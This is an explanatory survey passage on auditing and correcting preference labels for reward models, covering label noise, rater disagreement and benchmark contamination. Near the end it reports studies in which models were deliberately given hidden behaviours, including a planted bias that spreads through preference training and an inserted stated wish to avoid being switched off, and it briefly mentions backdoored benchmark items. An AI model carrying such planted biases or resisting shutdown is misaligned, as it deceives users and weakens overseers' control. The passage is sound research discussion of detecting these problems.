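The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, but neural networks have more complicated losses. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, influence scores for neural networks instead approximate the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly how the model would change if one training example's weight changed while the model stayed close to its current predictions. Retraining from scratch could give a different result.

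Approximating the Hessian is another source of error. The reward models in the HH-RLHF experiments each had about 42 million trainable parameters, so a full Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. Min and colleagues used an approximation called DataInf, whose worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. They couldn't measure the actual error because the exact calculation was infeasible. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes that influence scores may be little affected by some approximation errors but very sensitive to others.

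In an earlier test, DataInf did poorly when harmful examples were rare. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, then tried to trace harmful responses back to the harmful examples. When half the examples were harmful, DataInf ranked a harmful one as the most influential 92.5% of the time. When 20 of 250 were harmful, it did so 7% of the time with one model and 10% with another, about as often as guessing would. Li and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, that changes in a model's parameters don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behaviour.

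The HH-RLHF results were better even though planted errors were rarer there. One likely reason is that Min and colleagues combined the gradients of many validation pairs, while Li and colleagues started from one response at a time, which gives a noisier signal.

Li and colleagues had much more success when they looked for training examples with similar internal representations, identifying a harmful example at least 96% of the time. That method suits harmful text better than wrong labels, because reversing a label leaves both responses unchanged. In the HH-RLHF experiments, two methods based on distances between representations had AUCs below 0.6.

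For preference labels, the Hessian seems worth computing. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a small reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and removed the pairs that looked most harmful. Choosing pairs by gradient similarity worked about as well as choosing them at random, while influence scores, which use the Hessian, did better when 10% of the pairs were removed.

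### Looking for a bias nobody has named

Teams that don't suspect a particular problem can start from the training data. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied seven preference datasets with a sparse autoencoder, the feature-finding tool described earlier. They applied it to the difference between the two responses in each pair and had a language model describe each of the 32 features it found. They estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

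The strongest preference the researchers report in data from LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers, was against refusals. They did not have to name refusals in advance to find it. Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31%, and the winning response was often toxic. HH-RLHF's raters had the opposite preference and tended to reject responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. When the researchers relabelled the harmful LMArena examples and retrained, safety on RewardBench 2 rose by 37% without lowering overall performance.

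Someone still had to decide that this preference was a fault. In another dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered the win rate by 34%, which could reflect a legitimate taste. A clean set can help with this decision. If trusted raters show the same preference, the training labels are probably not at fault. If they don't, the feature is a good candidate for a targeted validation set.

The feature descriptions are incomplete, and the features only correlate with raters' choices. On average, the features captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, so this kind of inspection could miss a bias that has no matching feature.

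*SAFER* also uses a sparse autoencoder, but starts with a chosen topic, safety. The researchers selected 32 features that GPT-4o had rated as strongly related to safety. They removed the training pairs in which the preferred response looked least safe compared with the rejected one. With 4% of pairs removed, safety accuracy on RewardBench rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller reward model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger. Removing more pairs gave no further gain. The researchers suggest that heavier pruning discards rare but useful borderline cases.

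Some of their examples show how this could happen. In one, a prompt asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and raters preferred writing advice to a refusal. They were surely correct, yet the method gave the pair a negative safety score. Collecting a few trusted labels for the lowest-scoring pairs would help catch such mistakes before anyone deletes the data.

### Reweighting and correcting labels

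A trusted set can also guide training directly, by giving doubtful pairs less weight. In the earlier example with 20% random flips, raters prefer response A 90% of the time, but only 74% of the training labels are for A. Counting each label for A about 3.2 times as heavily as each label for B would restore the 90%, but nobody knows the right weights beforehand.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) compares two ways of learning weights for training pairs. In both, a small network sets each pair's weight according to the implicit rewards of its responses. One method adjusts this network to reduce the loss on a clean set, which gives more weight to pairs whose gradients agree with the clean set's gradient. This again uses gradient similarity, recalculated throughout training. The other method uses no clean labels.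 It translates prompts into Chinese and back, then adjusts the network so that the model's confident preferences stay the same for the reworded prompts.

The clean sets contained 256 pairs for summaries and 512 for dialogue. The researchers reversed a label in these sets only when three language models all judged it wrong. They then trained policies on data with random flips and had GPT-5.1 compare the responses with those from ordinary direct preference optimisation. The table shows how often each method won:

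| Training labels flipped | Summaries, clean set | Summaries, no clean set | Dialogue, clean set | Dialogue, no clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.8% | 61.6% | 58.9% | 65.1% |
| 30% | 61.9% | 61.1% | 73.4% | 74.0% |
| 40% | 62.6% | 61.1% | 39.0% | 40.6% |

The clean set gave no consistent advantage. Qu and colleagues suggest that a few hundred pairs may not represent the full range of preferences, even if the labels are correct. Their experiments also used only random label flips. A model that has learned a shared bias may prefer the flattering answer however someone words the prompt, so consistency alone probably wouldn't correct the bias, and trusted labels should matter more.

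The clean set for reweighting also has to be built differently from the Concise set. The method's theory assumes that a pair's chance of entering the clean set doesn't depend on which response is better. The Concise set deliberately violates this assumption by including only pairs in which the shorter response won. That makes it good at exposing a length bias, but a model trained to do well on it could learn to prefer short answers regardless of quality.

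Min and colleagues also tried correcting the rater's standard instead of individual labels. They simulated an expert who labelled 432 pairs and a less skilled rater who labelled 8,218. The two gave different weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The researchers used influence scores to find which of the second rater's labels conflicted with the expert's, and a simple classifier used them to adjust the rater's weights. Agreement with the expert rose by 15.8 percentage points from about 73%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. Real raters may be harder to correct because they don't apply a fixed formula.

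### Judging the repair

After relabelling suspect pairs, developers need to know whether the new model is better. The set that picked the pairs can't give an independent answer, because the repair was designed to lower the loss on that set. The sycophancy experiment in HH-RLHF shows the danger. Min and colleagues reversed the most suspect labels, retrained, and measured accuracy on the Less Sycophantic set that had chosen them. They also used a More Sycophantic set of 150 pairs, in which raters had preferred the more flattering response:

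| Training labels | Less Sycophantic | More Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| With planted errors | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| After reversing 2.09% | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| After reversing 4.17% | 62.0% | 69.3% |
| After reversing 6.26% | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Original, without planted errors | 62.6% | 74.0% |

On the Less Sycophantic set, the largest repair beat even the model trained on the original labels by nine points. The researchers suggest that it also removed biases already present in HH-RLHF. But accuracy on the other set fell by six points, so the model may partly have learned to distrust agreeable answers even when they were better. With so few pairs, neither change is measured precisely.

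The length experiment is harder to interpret because even the model trained on the original labels ranked about 49% of the full validation split correctly, which is no better than guessing.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used 100 validation pairs to compute influence scores and about 1,000 untouched pairs for the final test. Their best result, from removing 10% of the training data, was a gain of 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. By the earlier sample-size formula, reliably detecting a gain that small would take about 3,500 pairs if the models disagreed on 10% of them, so the test was too small to show whether removing the data helped.

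When the clean set is large, setting some pairs aside for diagnosis only slightly reduces the sensitivity of the final evaluation. A team with 2,000 clean pairs could use 100 to look for bad labels and keep 1,900 for the evaluation. At 10% disagreement, the smallest change it could reliably detect would rise only from 1.98 to 2.03 points. The pairs kept for the evaluation should include some in which the better answer has the suspected feature, as with the flattery pairs proposed for GPT-4o.

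## How can one tell whether the validation labels are right?

The labels in a clean validation set also come from people, and other people dispute them. In the HH-RLHF audit described earlier, human checkers judged 13 of 100 randomly chosen labels wrong. Wu's participants disagreed far more often, matching the recorded labels on only 56.1% of pairs from the same dataset, where random guessing would match half. These two results would be hard to reconcile if every mismatch were the original rater's mistake. Some mismatches are probably mistakes by the people checking, and others may not be mistakes at all.

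### What a disputed label can mean

When two raters choose different responses, there are four possible explanations, and each calls for a different treatment:

| Explanation | Example | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The user asks for a 10 AM meeting, and a hurried rater approves the response that books 2 PM | Correct the label |
| A difference in values | Asked about physically disciplining a pet, one response refuses and the other answers, and raters disagree about which is right | Keep every rater's vote, and decide openly whose view sets the standard |
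| A different reading of the question | Told to pick the more helpful reply, one rater looks for information and another for sympathy | Rewrite the instructions and collect new labels |
| No preference | Both replies are polite answers to "Hello" | Record a tie and leave the pair out of preference accuracy |

A split vote looks the same in all four cases, so counting votes doesn't identify the cause. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for causes in two datasets with several raters per pair. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read 50 disputed pairs from each. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, and ambiguous prompts contributed to 20% and 22%. Faults in the responses, which some raters miss or take less seriously than others, contributed to 14% and 24%.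 The researchers concluded that most disagreements reflect individual taste, but they inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters. If a rater clicks the wrong button on a pair with one long and one short answer, the vote can look the same as a preference for short answers.

Asking the raters to explain their labels is slower but more informative. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had people label whether one sentence followed from another and explain each label. In a second round, raters judged whether each explanation supported its label. If two labels both have valid explanations, the disagreement is real, while a label without one is an error. The same procedure could work for preference pairs. But Wu's participants gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made, so evaluators would need to check explanations against the responses, not just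 for plausibility.

### What random mistakes do to the score

Slips are the easiest of the four to analyse. Suppose a fraction η of the validation labels are wrong, and that errors are equally common on the pairs a model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so the formula for flipped training labels applies again:

observed accuracy = η + (1 − 2η) × true accuracy.

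If 13% of the validation labels are flipped (η = 0.13), a model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly has a measured accuracy of 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.80, or 72%. A perfect model scores 87%. If a model's true accuracy falls by five points, its measured accuracy falls by 0.74 × 5, or 3.7 points.

If label errors are independent and η is below one half, the better of two models still has the higher expected score, but detecting the difference takes more pairs. Wrong labels don't change how often two models prefer different responses, but they shrink the measured fall to 0.74 of its true size. In the earlier sample-size formula, this multiplies the required number of pairs by 1/0.74², or about 1.8. Detecting a one-point fall at 10% disagreement therefore takes about 14,300 pairs instead of 7,800.

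Evaluators can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true accuracy, but they need a good estimate of η. If an audit finds 13 errors in 100 labels, the real error rate could be from about 8% to 21%. An observed accuracy of 72% would then correspond to a true accuracy between 76% and 88%.

Log loss doesn't have the same protection. Suppose two models rank every pair correctly, one with margins of 6 and the other with margins of 2. On correct labels, the more confident model has the lower loss, 0.002 against 0.13. If 13% of the labels are wrong, the more confident model's loss rises to 0.78 and the other's to only 0.39, so the order reverses. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) makes the same distinction for ranking systems. For some measures, the expected score on noisy labels is a straight-line function of the clean score, as it is for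 accuracy here, while other measures can favour the wrong system.

Real mistakes are also less evenly spread than the formula assumes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared image-recognition models on original and corrected test labels. As the researchers raised the share of test images with wrong original labels, some pairs of models switched rank. Errors that the validation labels share with the training labels are especially harmful, because a model gets credit for repeating them.

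### Answers with no preference behind them

A rater can accidentally misreport a preference only if they have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in the ICML paper *Position* that raters often don't. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart gave close to random answers.

The researchers sort ratings into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no real view. A constructed preference is one the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so it carries some information but may change with the wording. A measurement artefact comes from misreading the response or misusing the scale. The last type is a genuine preference, which may still be unsettled. To tell the types apart, the researchers propose testing whether a rater answers consistently over time, across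 different wordings and orderings, and on related items.

The researchers applied two of these tests to existing data. People in PRISM score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and the researchers found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as genuine but unsettled. These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings and depend on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a view about the exchange.

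To examine the effect of wording, they used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The two prompts may not be quite equivalent, though. One asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms" and the other how to "maximize reactor power output", and raters scored the first about 15 points higher on average.

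The researchers also estimated how much unreliable raters affect the final labels. To measure consistency without repeated items, they compared how much each person's ratings varied within one type of harm with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. According to the paper, filtering out the less consistent raters changes the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix simulation drew five raters at a time. Compared with using everyone, 17 prompts changed verdict with only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 with only the less consistent half.

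According to the paper's abstract, filtering also shifts the mean rating by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. In the detailed results, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, with the more consistent half rating prompts as more harmful. Removing one half would move the overall mean by only about half that gap.

The less consistent raters may still have been right. Prompts about the same type of harm can differ greatly in severity, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones will give more varied ratings than one who condemns them all. The result does show that the choice of raters can change many labels.

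Ghafouri and colleagues concede that raters' preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better, as with the meeting time. They are more worried about judgements of political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice. They also warn that a rater can consistently answer the wrong question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the evaluators meant something else.

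### What each remedy proves

Repeated items measure how much of a label is chance. If each judgement has an independent probability e of departing from the rater's settled preference, two judgements of the same pair agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, which corresponds to a label error rate, e, of 20%. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, but only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the true overall agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%.

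Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch most people who answer at random, but not to rank careful raters. Someone whose true rate of agreement with their own earlier answers is 80% will usually score between 65% and 95% on 20 repeats.

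The repeats should also reverse the order of the two responses. Otherwise, a rater who always clicks the left-hand response will appear perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used reversed repeats, along with catch items in which both responses were identical. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Yet the correlation between different raters was only 0.69 for judgements of form and 0.45 for judgements of meaning. The raters were too consistent to have been guessing, so they may well have understood "meaning" differently from one another.

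Raters can also contradict themselves across pairs by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified evaluators often did this when comparing complex, high-quality responses. Repeating all of the study's checks with human experts would have cost about $82,000 and taken 100 days, so most teams can test only a sample.

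Using several raters reduces random errors but makes a shared bias harder to see. If each rater independently has a 20% chance of error, the majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. But if 60% of raters would choose a flattering answer over a better one, a majority of three chooses it 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%.

Comparing independent labels also gives a rough error rate. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) had people relabel 5% of its 1,331 pairs without seeing each other's answers, and they agreed about 80% of the time. If the labelers' errors are independent and equally common, the formula for repeated items implies that each label has about an 11% chance of being wrong. Shared errors would make the true rate higher.

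Some apparent disagreement between raters comes from ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of disagreements were between a rater who called a tie and one who picked a side. When both raters picked a side, they agreed well. A rating form that doesn't allow ties turns many of them into arbitrary labels.

Experts can recognise errors that other raters miss, although expertise in mathematics, for example, doesn't qualify them to decide how blunt a chatbot should be. They also need clear instructions. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) paid experts $250 an hour to judge answers about images. In pilot rounds, some objected to points the image couldn't settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers told raters to concentrate on major errors and omissions, unanimous agreement about correctness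 rose from 61% to 75%, which suggests that many of the original disputes came from different readings of the task.

In adjudication, raters discuss the pairs they disagree on. When three annotators with PhDs did this for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), their agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. The higher figure isn't independent evidence that the labels are right, because raters may have changed their labels after someone spotted a factual error or because someone argued more forcefully. Evaluators should record the reason for each change so that someone else can check it. Language models are risky adjudicators for a similar reason. When Wu told models which response they had preferred and then pressed them to change their minds, the median model did so 91% of the time.

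Labels depend least on raters' opinions when the items have checkable answers, but an answer key covers only the final answer. Yasunaga and colleagues used keys for mathematics and college-exam questions, then asked experts to read the reasoning. The experts found flawed reasoning behind so many correct answers that the researchers discarded 40% of the samples. Labels based only on the keys would have favored those flawed responses. A key also can't show whether an answer flatters the user.

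Reward models can help decide which labels people should recheck. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models as a filter that kept some labels and reversed others. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals. With an older reward model as the filter, they agreed with only 69% of the kept labels and 57% of the reversals, so a team would need to test its filter against human judgements before trusting it.

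### The bias from keeping only agreed pairs

The easiest way to handle comparisons that raters disagree on is to delete them. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because raters could not reach a consensus. Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2 also left out pairs with high disagreement. Such filtering removes many labeling mistakes, but it also changes what the validation set measures.

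Suppose three people label each pair, and evaluators keep only unanimous verdicts. If a fraction p of the population prefers response A, the chance of keeping the pair is p³ + (1 − p)³. For many pairs with the same p, the results are:

| People who prefer A | Pairs kept | Kept labels that favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 77% |
| 70% | 37% | 93% |
| 80% | 52% | 98% |
| 90% | 73% | over 99% |

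The filter keeps only pairs with three unanimous votes, so it discards nearly two thirds of the pairs on which people split 70 to 30. The labels it keeps from those pairs split 93 to 7, so a correct prediction of 70% looks underconfident, as it also does with majority-vote labels. When people split 60 to 40, 23% of the kept labels record the minority's choice.

Filtering for unanimous pairs also inflates accuracy. If people split 95 to 5 on half the pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half, the best possible model matches 77.5% of individual raters' labels. The same model matches 94% on the unanimous pairs, so scores from filtered and unfiltered sets aren't comparable.

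The damage is worse if drift affects the contested pairs. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair that compares a flattering answer with a franker one. The filter would delete three quarters of those pairs, and half of the remaining labels would favour flattery. Validation on such a set could easily fail to detect a fault like the one in GPT-4o.

Dropping raters has a similar effect. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* left out one of its six annotators, whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the rest. Removing such a person raises agreement whether they were careless or just had different tastes. Having annotators repeat some comparisons would help distinguish the two.

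Asking raters how sure they are also helps. For *PADMÉ* (2026), three people labelled each pair and said whether they were guessing, leaning or certain. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. Two people who guess differently probably have no preference, and evaluators can record a tie. If both are certain but disagree, they more likely differ in values or in how they read the question, so the pair deserves a closer look. The language models that filtered the *PADMÉ* data tended to discard pairs on which the raters disagreed, rather than pairs the raters were unsure about.

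Evaluators can also keep a pair but remove its doubtful label. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had different people rank overlapping groups of three responses to each prompt for their Chinese benchmark. When the rankings formed a loop, with A above B, B above C and C above A, the researchers treated all the responses in the loop as tied. Of the 24,920 possible pairs, from five responses to each of 2,492 prompts, 17,600 ended up with a preference. A single ranking mistake can turn several real preferences into ties, but the method doesn't force a winner where the rankings conflict.

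Contested pairs are useful as a separate stratum, scored against the raters' individual votes, because they can reveal overconfidence that agreed pairs don't. Zhang and colleagues found that one leading reward model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84% when raters agreed on a preference, and 76% when most raters called the pair a tie. Deleting a pair makes sense when there is no plausible basis for a preference, or when it contains an error that nobody can resolve, as long as evaluators report how many pairs they removed and why.

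### Whose preferences should the set represent?

Correcting slips and clarifying the instructions won't make everyone agree. LMArena's users and HH-RLHF's raters had opposite preferences about refusals. A model trained on one group's labels could appear to have drifted when checked against the other's, even if every label were accurate. Evaluators therefore need to choose the population or written standard before they collect labels.

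Excluding unreliable raters can alter that choice without anyone noticing. In PluriHarms, removing the less consistent half of the raters would make the labels stricter about harm. Age, politics and other personal traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the usual demographic checks might not reveal the change.

For some products, only a single user's preferences matter. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which one response meets a particular user's stated needs and the other was designed not to. Human raters scored the preferred responses at 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting those needs and the rejected ones at about 1.5. Both scored well for general quality. The best reward model reached 75.9% accuracy in its strongest subject area.

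That result is harder to interpret than it looks because the main test didn't show the reward models the user's history, so they had no direct information about whose preferences to predict. They could still beat guessing because personal needs overlap with what most people want. The preferred responses were also somewhat better in general (in one subject area, they scored 4.97 for helpfulness and the others scored 4.30), so a model could gain some accuracy without any information about the user.

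*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had users compare answers to their own past questions, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other 41.9%, and called the rest about the same. Automated evaluators chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the users did. An outside labeller might make the same mistake, and several outsiders who agreed would not be better evidence than the user's own choice. But users' choices are noisy too, as the repeat test showed, so the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs where users had called one answer much better. Its accuracy of 72.8% was therefore measured on 291 of the 673 judgements in which users had preferred one answer.

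If a validation set is meant for a broad public, its builders should record each rater's group, where raters consent, and score models separately on each group's labels. Suppose one group makes up 60% of users and another 40%. If a new model loses two points of accuracy on the larger group's labels and gains three on the smaller group's, the weighted average stays the same. Only the separate scores show that the model has moved away from what most users want.

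## How does a validation set lose its independence?

Even a carefully labelled validation set is useful only if its remaining errors differ from those in the training data. Shared errors can make the worse of two models score higher, whereas independent errors only narrow the better model's lead.

Suppose the training raters and the validation raters both prefer the longer, worse answer on 10% of pairs. One model has learned this preference and another hasn't. On the other 90% of pairs the labels are right and both models rank 80% correctly, which adds 72 points to each score. On the affected pairs, the biased model matches every label and the unbiased one matches none:

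| | Biased model | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 82% | 72% |
| True accuracy | 72% | 82% |

A ten-point loss appears as a ten-point gain, and a larger validation set only makes the wrong result look more certain. With 2,000 pairs, the biased model would win all 200 affected pairs. If the models agreed on the rest, the paired test would give a z of 14 in the biased model's favour.

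The two groups of raters don't have to share the error completely. If a fraction s of pairs is affected, and a fraction a of the validation labels on those pairs repeats the training error, the biased model's measured lead is

s × (2a − 1).

With s at 10%, the biased model leads by four points when 70% of those labels repeat the error, and the models tie when half do. When 40% repeat it, the unbiased model leads by two points, compared with ten if none did. Validation raters can share some of the bias and still favor the unbiased model, though their labels will understate the damage.

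An audit can show whether two groups of raters share errors. If each group mislabels 10% of pairs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of pairs, or about five out of 500. If experts find that both were wrong on 25 of the 500, the errors are clearly related. Some of the overlap may come from pairs that are hard for everyone, so the experts should also check whether the mistakes favour a particular feature, such as length. The audit won't reveal a bias that the experts share with the raters.

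### Validation pairs that reach training

A validation set loses its independence most directly when a team trains on its pairs, which can happen without the team copying them. In 2024 Skywork AI released 80,000 preference pairs for training reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who compiled the pairs, reported that one of their models ranked first on RewardBench. Lambert, one of RewardBench's creators, then described an overlap between the Skywork pairs and the benchmark in a note posted as natolambert, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

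Lambert called the overlap unintentional. It came from a dataset whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B wrote through Magpie, a method that gives a language model an empty chat template and has it invent the user's prompt. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the same prompts, which the model then reproduced.

The search looked for sequences of at least seven words shared by prompts from both sources. The published counts total 673 RewardBench prompts, 530 of them about mathematics or programming. Some matches may be stock phrases, and the search covered only prompts, so it doesn't show that the labelled responses leaked. Lambert released a cleaned version of the collection, and the leaderboard now flags models known to have trained on the original.

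Even a small leak matters when evaluators are looking for small changes. If 5% of the validation pairs leak and the new model ranks all of them correctly instead of 70%, its score rises by 1.5 points, enough to hide a real drop of the same size.

Removing exact matches before training is easy, but rewritten pairs are harder to find. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, measured how much a rewritten test can help a model. They took 5,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and had a language model paraphrase each one four times. They then discarded paraphrases that shared too long a sequence of words with any test question. Training a small Qwen model on the remainder raised its score from 58.5% to 93.4%. (The researchers had also planted a hidden behaviour in 5% of the questions, but the other 95% were ordinary.)

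Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, tried a test that outsiders can use when developers don't publish their training data, because it needs only the finished model. Many questions in JudgeBench, a test for models that judge answers, end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Wang removed that instruction and the repeated letters from 154 examples, which didn't change whether the answers were correct. The accuracy of Skywork's best second-generation reward model fell by 13.6 points, from 80.5% to 66.9%. Four other Skywork models of the same size lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points.

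The larger drop suggests that the best model had adapted to the wording of the test. As Wang acknowledges, it doesn't prove that the test questions were in the model's training data. The test is also small, so the difference amounts to about a dozen pairs, and Wang is the lead author on *HelpSteer3-Preference*, whose reward models compete with Skywork's. But the method takes little work, and a team can apply it to its own validation set by rewording the pairs and checking whether the new model loses more accuracy than the reference model.

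A leak can also enter through the starting model. Wang notes that Skywork's Llama-based model scored 6.4 points higher across seven tests than a model trained on the same preference pairs but built on the newer Qwen3. Llama may have seen some of the test material, or it may be better suited to the task. Building the reference model from the same starting model removes most of this problem, because both models then benefit from any earlier leak.

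The main safeguard against new leaks is sealed storage, which means keeping the pairs off the public internet and away from the people and programs that assemble training data. Sending the pairs to an outside company's model for scoring weakens this protection unless the company agrees not to keep them. An overlap search cannot show that the pairs have not leaked, because it can find only the kinds of similarity it is designed to detect.

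### One judge for both sets

A validation set can lose its independence by sharing a labeller with the training set, even if the two have no text in common. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, two public training sets. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, it also determined the preferred responses for some of the difficult chat prompts in RewardBench. A reward model trained on GPT-4's choices could gain points on those prompts by reproducing its mistakes. These mistakes are unlikely to be random, because GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. Nobody has reported how many points this adds.

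*DeepResearch RewardBench* discusses the same problem in its own test, which asks models to rank long research reports. The preference labels came from scores that Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini gave the reports. If language models tend to prefer the same reports, the test will favour language models acting as judges over conventional reward models. The language-model judges did score higher, so the paper's concern about circularity is reasonable.

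They give three replies. Neither of the main labelling models is among the 19 they tested, people checked every label, and conventional reward models keep a consistent order across different parts of the test. The human check is the strongest reply, because people with doctorates or studying for them ranked the reports independently. The third reply doesn't really address the concern, because a preference shared by language models could raise all their scores relative to conventional reward models without changing the order of the conventional ones.

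The first reply is also open to doubt, because models from the same company often have similar training. The three highest scorers on pairs were GPT-4.1 at 91.9%, Kimi-K2-Instruct at 87.5% and Gemini-2.5-Flash at 81.9%. The researchers had used GPT-4.1 for some early scoring, and a model closely related to each of the other two to score or filter the reports. All three may have done well because they are capable models, and Gemini-2.5-Flash beat the next model by only one pair out of 160. Having only people relabel a sample, without seeing the machine scores, would help settle the question.

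The usual safeguard is to use different raters for the training and validation sets, preferably from different suppliers. If language models must label both sets, they should at least come from different families. Different suppliers may still recruit the same people or give them similar instructions, and models from different families may have learned from much of the same text.

A new vendor may also apply a different standard. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, labels managed by Scale AI clustered around a clear preference for one response, while those managed by Translated clustered around no preference. The researchers suspect that the vendors trained their raters differently, but the prompts also differed, since Translated handled the multilingual ones. Evaluators can separate the raters' habits from the difficulty of the prompts by having both vendors label the same few hundred pairs.

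### Responses from the model under training

Developers often collect preferences on responses written by the model they are about to train. If that model's better answers happen to share an irrelevant feature, even perfect raters will produce labels that favour the feature.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built such a model for *Alignment Tampering*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They trained it to answer prompts containing the words "can you" in one of two ways. About half the time it wrote a helpful, safe answer that kept mentioning "AI". Otherwise it wrote a poor and often harmful answer without the word. They sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best with the worst.

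Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. But when the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs that differed mainly in whether they used "AI", it chose the version without the word 79.4% of the time. Twenty people judged responses to 1,000 of the prompts, and their choices showed a similar pattern. Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 36.05% of those pairs, and only the rejected one did in 1.31%.

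An ordinary held-out split of these pairs would be almost useless for detecting the bias. A reward model that only checked for the word "AI" and guessed when both or neither response contained it would score

41.21% + ½ × 58.67% ≈ 71%.

That is about as accurate as the reward models Baumgärtner and colleagues trained on real HH-RLHF pairs. Having experts relabel the pairs wouldn't help, because the existing labels are mostly right.

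The bias became visible when the researchers tested the reward model on responses from another source. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to write two similar answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, one that used "AI" often and one that didn't. The reward model scored the "AI" version higher 76.9% of the time. The implicit rewards of a language model trained directly on the pairs favored the "AI" version 74.4% of the time.

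Training then raised the share of responses that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to 100%, both with a separate reward model and with direct preference optimisation. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses without further training raised the share from 20% to 60%. When the researchers repeated this last test with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a stated desire to avoid being switched off, all nine became more common.

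The original model was an extreme case, since its answers without the word "AI" often told users to do harmful things. In a milder version, where answers mentioning "AI" were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised the share of answers mentioning it from 11.0% to 33.2%. When answers with and without the word were about equally good, the share didn't rise. The researchers deliberately trained these links between quality and bias, and they say it is an open question whether the problem arises naturally.

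Several remedies worked only partly. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the share of responses mentioning "AI" to 59% and 67%, but the trained policies beat the original model only 64% and 70% of the time. A third reward model produced a policy that won more than 90% of the time, but every response mentioned "AI". Collecting new preferences from the trained policy and repeating the process slowed the spread of the word by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly.

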